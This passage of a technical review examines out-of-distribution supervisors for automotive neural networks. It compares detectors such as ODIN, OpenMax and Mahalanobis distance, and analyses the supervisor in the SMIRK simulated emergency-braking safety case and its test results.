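| WRN-40 | 0.878 / 0.854 / 0.865 | 0.894 / 0.865 / 0.895 | 0.835 / 0.875 / 0.838 |

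The linear trend from 2019 held only for Tiny ImageNet. For house numbers, the worst results improved as accuracy rose, but there was no clear linear trend. For noise, the points were scattered. Henriksson and colleagues suggest that this may be because they generated new noise for each experiment. That is unlikely to explain much of the scatter, since with 10,000 images in each set, random sampling would typically change AUROC by no more than about 0.005.

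The study's most important finding is that networks with almost equal accuracy can differ widely in how easy they are to supervise. Among copies whose accuracy differed by less than a tenth of a percentage point, AUROC varied by as much as 0.10 on Tiny ImageNet and 0.20 on house numbers. Bad settings cannot fully explain this, because results also varied for the softmax baseline, which has no settings. The training results did not indicate which copies would be easier to supervise. Henriksson and colleagues conclude that safety arguments for such systems need to address this.

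It is less clear how much of the variation comes from small changes within one network. The plots combine four network designs and three supervisors, and the best copies alone range from 0.835 to 0.972 on house numbers, so some of the 0.20 variation comes from differences between designs. Training each design several times from different random starting points would separate the two effects. Still, a supervisor's test result for one network is weak evidence about another with the same accuracy, so engineers would have to repeat the test after retraining.

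VGG16 did far worse than chance on noise. With ODIN, a random noise image had a higher anomaly score than a random photograph only 5.5% of the time. The researchers explain that noise stimulates the network more strongly than its training images do, so the network treats noise as highly familiar. The way they made the noise may have contributed. They drew pixel values from a bell curve with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1, which puts about 62% of values outside the range from 0 to 1. Liang and colleagues used the same curve but clipped the values to that range, and the journal study mentions no clipping. VGG16 copies with 85% to 92% accuracy did not have the problem. It appeared later in training, which Henriksson and colleagues attribute to overfitting.

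OpenMax had led in most of the 2019 runs, but in the journal study it trailed the baseline in 11 of 12 comparisons. Henriksson and colleagues point out that its designers meant it to make a single decision, rejecting an image when "unknown" is the most probable class, whereas AUROC measures performance over all thresholds. This does not explain why OpenMax did better in 2019, when they also used AUROC. A change in the scoring may be responsible. In the 2019 paper they describe rejecting every image for which "unknown" comes first, but in the journal study they describe only a score of one minus the highest probability. They don't specify whether "unknown" counts as a class in that formula. If it does, the car image from the OpenMax example, with 76% for unknown, would get a low anomaly score of 0.24.

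ODIN beat the baseline in only half of the 12 comparisons, even though the tuning favoured it. Henriksson and colleagues tried 168 settings for ODIN and 50 for OpenMax, and kept those with the best average AUROC over the outlier sets. In one place they report doing this once per supervisor, and in another they report doing it for each network. In their own framework, they had ruled out letting a supervisor use information from the test outliers.

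Liang and colleagues report that the choice of outliers for tuning ODIN seems unimportant. Li and colleagues found that the choice mattered for a detector based on distances between a network's internal features. When they kept only the features that best separated one outlier set from the normal images, the detector improved on that set and got worse on others. Tuning a supervisor on fog could therefore make it worse at detecting snow.

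### Does accuracy help in other studies?

The strongest support for the 2019 trend comes from *Open-Set Recognition* (Vaze, Han and colleagues, 2021), which studied how well classifiers detect objects from new classes. Across small standard datasets, accuracy and AUROC had a correlation of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect straight line. The correlation is partly due to some datasets being easier than others, since an easy one such as handwritten digits gives high values for both. The test on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, avoids this problem because every network learned the same 1,000 classes. The correlation there was 0.88 for new classes that resembled the known ones and 0.63 for more distinct ones. Among ResNet networks, it was at least 0.99.

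Vaze and colleagues explain the link through calibration, which is how closely a network's confidence matches how often it is right. More accurate networks should be better calibrated, which makes low confidence a better sign of a new class. Vaze's team improved the softmax baseline with longer training, more augmentation and other general techniques, and switched from the highest probability to the highest raw score. Together, these changes gave the best published results on four of six benchmarks.

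A car's camera system has to find objects as well as classify them. *Open-Set Recognition in the Age of Vision-Language Models* (2024) tested networks that connect images with text, and the correlation appeared to hold for classifiers but not clearly for object detectors. The detector best at finding known objects was the worst at recognising unknown ones.

CIFAR-10 is also a limited basis for conclusions about cars, since its images are only 32 pixels square. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), a benchmark for OOD detection, places more weight on large datasets such as ImageNet. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, used ImageNet to isolate the effect of training. They tested 21 detectors on 56 networks with the same ResNet-50 design, each trained differently, using eight outlier sets. The detectors included the softmax baseline and ODIN but not OpenMax.

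Average AUROC rose with accuracy until accuracy reached 76.2%, the level of the standard ResNet-50, and then fell slightly. The rank correlation between the two was 0.38 below that level and −0.08 above it, so above it accuracy was almost no help in predicting AUROC. Most of the less accurate networks had gone through adversarial training, which uses deliberately manipulated images and lowers accuracy, so even the initial rise may reflect the training method. The techniques that raised accuracy, such as blending two training images into one, tended to compress the network's internal features and increase the overlap between familiar and unfamiliar images.

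Krumpl and colleagues also measured how much of the variation in AUROC each factor explained. The type of outlier explained 34%, and the pairing of network and detector explained 21%, far more than the network or the detector alone. This supports, on a much larger scale, the Swedish finding that how well a supervisor works depends on the network it monitors.

Their results suggest one reason accuracy helps the softmax baseline. Its AUROC was 0.907 when they compared outliers with correctly classified normal images, but only 0.677 with misclassified ones. A more accurate network misclassifies fewer normal images, so fewer of them look like outliers. If the same two values applied to the 2019 study, the rise in accuracy from 86.1% to 94.6% would add about 0.02 to AUROC. The actual increase was 0.07, so most of it would need another explanation.

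For networks with unusual training, Krumpl and colleagues recommend detectors that use distances or statistics of internal features. One of these, GRAM, had the second-best average rank and was among the most consistent. In 2026, researchers compared nine detectors on simulated and real driving images, with three artificial weather changes and four kinds of deliberate attack. Their results support a similar choice, since distance-based detectors performed best and most steadily. Detectors that estimate how densely the training data cover a region did almost as well, while those that try to rebuild the image, as an autoencoder does, were less reliable.

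## The supervisor's place in a safety argument

The case that Henriksson and colleagues made in their second 2019 paper for requiring a supervisor under SOTIF rests on four premises:

1. Input unlike the training data is a hazard even when nothing in the car has malfunctioned.
2. Engineers cannot list or test all such input before the car is on the road.
3. A supervisor can catch enough of it.
4. Rejecting an input leaves the car in a safer state than using it.

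In *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) note, as Guérin and colleagues do, that a system may handle unfamiliar input correctly. But nobody can guarantee that it will, because a safety case covers only the conditions its authors assumed. The evidence that the network is safe therefore doesn't apply to unfamiliar input.

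There are too many possible images to specify or test them all. This limits what engineers can know about the supervisor, which also has to assess images that nobody could collect for its tests.

Whether a supervisor catches enough is much less certain. The 2019 paper gives no figure for "enough". It acknowledges that supervisors for automated driving "are not yet sufficiently understood" and calls for more research before anyone tries to verify such a system under SOTIF.

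Whether it is safer to reject an image depends on the driving function. A highway pilot can slow down when its supervisor rejects an image, but if an emergency braking system ignores a rejected image, the car drives on.

Even if all four premises hold, SOTIF allows engineers to improve the network or narrow the operational design domain (ODD) instead of adding a supervisor. A supervisor becomes necessary only if those measures leave too much risk. Narrowing the ODD often creates a need for some monitor anyway. For example, if the ODD excludes fog, the car has to detect it, though a visibility sensor might be enough.

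### One network guarding another

Henriksson and colleagues answered the "catch-22" of one neural network guarding another by pointing to redundancy. Two imperfect components can be safer than one if they rarely fail together:

P(both fail) = P(network fails) × P(supervisor fails, given that the network fails)

If the network and the supervisor each fail on 1% of images and their failures are unrelated, both fail on one image in 10,000. If the supervisor instead fails on half of the images the network gets wrong, both fail on one in 200. The redundancy argument therefore depends on how often the supervisor fails when the network does, which engineers can measure only on the network's mistakes. Two networks trained on the same images may fail in the same places, and a supervisor that reads the network's own output, as the softmax baseline does, is even less independent.

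### SMIRK, a simulated emergency brake

Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022), in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, include a supervisor in a complete safety case. SMIRK is an open-source system that brakes a simulated car when it is about to hit a pedestrian on a country road and leaves all other driving tasks to the driver.

The team followed AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method from the University of York. Two of its creators, Paterson and Habli, also co-wrote the 2025 review. An AMLAS safety case starts with a main claim, here that the pedestrian recognition component meets its safety requirements within the ODD. Engineers break this into smaller claims until each is supported by a document, dataset or test result. They work through six stages: defining the component's role in the system, writing its safety requirements, managing the data, training the model,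 verifying it independently and testing it inside the whole system. The stages involve 34 of these documents, datasets and test results. One company led the development of SMIRK's model and another led its verification.

A workshop identified two hazards. SMIRK might miss a pedestrian, which could easily be fatal, but the driver can still brake. It might also brake for something that is not a pedestrian. This "ghost braking" can also be fatal, and the driver cannot counteract it. For that reason, Borg, Bronson and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI*, had judged ghost braking the main hazard. Their judgment assumes an attentive driver, but an emergency brake matters most when the driver has not seen the pedestrian and so cannot brake if SMIRK misses them too.

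Each hazard has its own requirement. SYS-ML-REQ1 requires the component to identify pedestrians when a collision is less than four seconds away. SYS-ML-REQ2 requires it to "reject false positive input that does not resemble the training data". This is the kind of requirement that the 2019 paper had called for, and SMIRK meets it with a supervisor in the following chain:

1. The radar detects an object, and the software calculates the time to collision from its speed and direction.
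2. If that time is under four seconds, a detector based on the YOLOv5 network searches the latest camera image for a pedestrian. It needs a confidence of at least 0.448.
3. If the detector finds one, SMIRK cuts out the box around the figure, stretches it to standard proportions and passes it to an autoencoder. SMIRK rejects the detection if the mean squared difference between the original and rebuilt pixels exceeds 0.004.
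4. A set of rules checks the result against common sense, for example that pedestrians do not fly.
5. If every check succeeds, SMIRK brakes with full force.

Because the autoencoder runs only after the detector has found a pedestrian, it can prevent ghost braking but cannot recover a missed pedestrian. In probabilities:

P(ghost braking) = P(false detection) × P(supervisor accepts it)

P(miss) = P(no detection) + P(correct detection) × P(supervisor rejects it)

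A supervisor in this position can only lower the first probability and raise the second. When the supervisor rejects a detection, SMIRK leaves the driver in control, which is the "acceptable system response" in the safety case. The 2021 plan was to request a handover to the driver.

Borg and colleagues first gave the autoencoder the whole camera image. This looked promising for detecting nightfall or heavy fog, but a single object changed the score too little for the supervisor to reject it. They switched to the cut-out box, so the final supervisor does not assess the surroundings, although unfamiliar surroundings were the hazard in the 2019 argument. They also turned the supervisor off for objects closer than 10 metres, where its scores were unreliable.

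The threshold of 0.004 rejects roughly as many validation images as there were outliers among them, so it depends on how many outliers the team chose to include.

### What the tests found

The independent testers used 208,884 simulated images. These showed a woman in business clothes, a child, a male construction worker, cubes and pyramids, none of which had appeared in the training data. The team judged the results against the limits in the table.

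| Measure | Limit | Detector alone | With supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections within 80 m | at least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Missed pedestrians within 50 m | at most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False positives per image within 80 m | at most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-image sequences with two or more misses | at most 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The detector alone exceeds the limit on false positives, so the safety case depends on the supervisor. Within 80 metres, the supervisor cut false positives from 330 to 23 and rejected every cube and pyramid. For these shapes, at least, the two networks did not make the same mistakes. The remaining 23 were real pedestrians whose bounding boxes fitted badly, and braking for them would have been right. But the evidence comes from only 40 simulated scenes, and many of the images are nearly identical.

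The supervisor increased the number of missed pedestrians from 210 to 2,972. It discarded nine correct detections for every false positive it removed. All 2,762 additional misses were within 50 metres, where the car has the least time to stop.

The construction worker accounts for 2,546 of them. The autoencoder had been trained on three adults in casual or business clothes, and in an earlier test with two other adults dressed in much the same way, it added only 20 misses. It rejected the worker, as its requirement specifies, because he does not resemble the training data, but the detector had recognised him correctly. Guérin and colleagues' objection that unfamiliar input and wrong predictions are different things applies here, where the rejected input showed a person in the road.

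This affects the worker more than the overall figures show. The three pedestrians followed identical scripts, so about a third of the images within 50 metres should show him. If so, SMIRK misses him in about 8% of the images that show him, which exceeds the 7% limit. Borg and colleagues checked the limits separately for children, whom they considered the hardest group, and found a miss rate of 0.81%. They report no such check for the worker, although SMIRK is also required to detect pedestrians regardless of their appearance.

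The limit on repeated misses is also unclear. The requirement as worded allows failures in 1% of five-image sequences, but the results table allows 3%. The detector alone would meet either limit, but SMIRK with the supervisor meets only the 3% limit.

SMIRK also permanently treats an object as an anomaly once the supervisor has rejected it. A single bad score as the car comes within four seconds of a collision can therefore prevent braking altogether, even if the next image looks normal.

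The team then tested the whole system in 25 scenarios with pedestrians and 13 with shapes, and repeated each with random changes of up to 10%. SMIRK never braked for a shape. It braked at the first opportunity in all 25 original pedestrian scenarios and avoided 23 collisions. In the other two, the pedestrian started only 15 or 20 metres ahead of the car. The worker appeared in four scenarios, or eight tests with the repeats. If the supervisor rejected him at random in 8% of images, all eight tests would still succeed about half the time, so these results do little to settle the concern.

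Borg and colleagues chose a very narrow ODD so that they could complete the safety case. It allows clear daytime weather, a top speed of 70 km/h, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. The only outliers are spheres, cubes, cones, pyramids and cylinders, which all share one simplified radar signature. The simulator contains only what someone adds to it, so the tests include none of the shadows, signs or animals that might cause ghost braking on a real road. The team states that nobody should use SMIRK in a real vehicle.

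### Supervising single pixels on real streets

Henriksson and colleagues tested a different supervisor on real street photographs. They used three segmentation networks, which assign every pixel to one of 19 classes such as road, car or person. All three were trained on Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes mostly from German cities.

For each pixel, a network produces 19 values, one per class. The researchers took up to a million correctly classified training pixels of each class and calculated the mean output μ and the covariance matrix S, which records how much the values vary and how they vary together. The anomaly score of a pixel with output o is its Mahalanobis distance from the typical output of its predicted class:

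D = √[(o − μ) S⁻¹ (o − μ)ᵀ]

For a single value, this is the number of standard deviations from the mean. Suppose that for correct road pixels, the "sidewalk" value has a standard deviation of 0.05 and the "sky" value has one of 0.001. If the two vary independently, an extra 0.05 for "sidewalk" adds one standard deviation, while the same amount for "sky" adds fifty. A road pixel that looks slightly like sky is therefore much more suspicious than one that looks slightly like sidewalk.

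The researchers assumed two safety requirements for illustration: risk of at most 15% and coverage of at least 50%. They defined risk as one minus the intersection over union. Intersection over union is the number of correctly labelled pixels of a class divided by the number of pixels given that label by the network, the human annotators or both. The table shows how much coverage remained at 15% risk. The three networks are PSPNet and two versions of DeepLab.

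| Images | PSPNet | DeepLab (MobileNet) | DeepLab (ResNet) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes, validation set | 99.2% | 98.2% | 98.7% |
| KITTI-360, training set (Karlsruhe) | 94.6% | 62.2% | 98.3% |
| KITTI-360, validation set (Karlsruhe) | 86.2% | 46.4% | 93.5% |
| BDD100K, United States | 0.08% | 0.06% | 0.61% |
| BDD100K, Israel | 0.16% | 0.01% | 0.07% |
| A2D2, south-eastern Germany | 0.27% | 0.01% | 42.7% |

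On the familiar streets of the Cityscapes validation images, the supervisor reduced the networks' risk from 18–20% to 15% by rejecting less than 2% of pixels. On the American images, even the best network still had a risk of 28.59% after the supervisor rejected half of the pixels. On A2D2, rejecting half brought its risk close to 15%, at 15.24%.

These are best-case results, because the researchers set 60 thresholds separately for each image, between its own lowest and highest distance. They acknowledge that a car could not do this while driving. A single fixed threshold would probably do worse, so the failures on BDD100K and A2D2 are more informative than the successes. Some of the failures may come from the data, since A2D2 divides some classes more finely than Cityscapes does and not all BDD100K cameras face forward.

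On several datasets, a stricter threshold raised PSPNet's risk because the supervisor was rejecting correct predictions. The coverage requirement also counts all pixels equally. Pedestrians fill a small part of most street images, so a supervisor could reject every pedestrian pixel and still keep well over half of the image.

The results are more useful during development, when engineers have labelled images and plenty of time. Henriksson and colleagues suggest dividing the ODD into parts and finding where a network fails, so that engineers can collect more training data for those parts or exclude them. Henriksson, Stig Ursing and colleagues had made a broader case for this in *Out-of-Distribution Detection as Support for Autonomous Driving Safety Lifecycle* (2023). Hodge and colleagues report that the paper proposed using the frequency and accuracy of OOD detections to help decide whether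 software is ready for release.

### What standards and reviewers now ask

The 2022 edition of SOTIF requires a safety case but lets each company decide what evidence is sufficient. ISO/PAS 8800, which covers artificial intelligence in road vehicles, was still a draft when Henriksson and colleagues cited it in the street-image study. ISO published it in December 2024. Like the 2019 version of SOTIF, it is a provisional specification, which ISO must turn into a full standard within six years or withdraw. In 2025, Hodge and colleagues still saw a need for a standard that defines how to measure and verify OOD detection.

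Hodge and colleagues want a detector's requirements to include numbers, such as a maximum false positive rate at a given true positive rate. SYS-ML-REQ2 has none, though SMIRK's separate limit on false positives partly makes up for this. They also warn against equating accuracy with safety. A monitor that is right 99% of the time and checks ten images a second would make a mistake every ten seconds on average. They therefore recommend redundant monitors that also cover the sensors, the driving context and the network's output.

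They think a good detector should also ignore differences that do not matter to the task. They cite the example of a robot that has learned to avoid collisions in buildings with white ceilings and should not become uncertain under a black one. The construction worker's clothes are also irrelevant to the task, but SMIRK's autoencoder cannot ignore them.

Another gap is speed, since Hodge and colleagues found that very few papers report how long a detector takes to run, and even fewer consider the longest time it could take. Borg and colleagues did time SMIRK's recognition component, which took a median of 22 milliseconds per image and a maximum of 51.6, within its limit of 100. That maximum is only the slowest run they observed, but a car maker would need a guaranteed upper bound on the vehicle's own computer.
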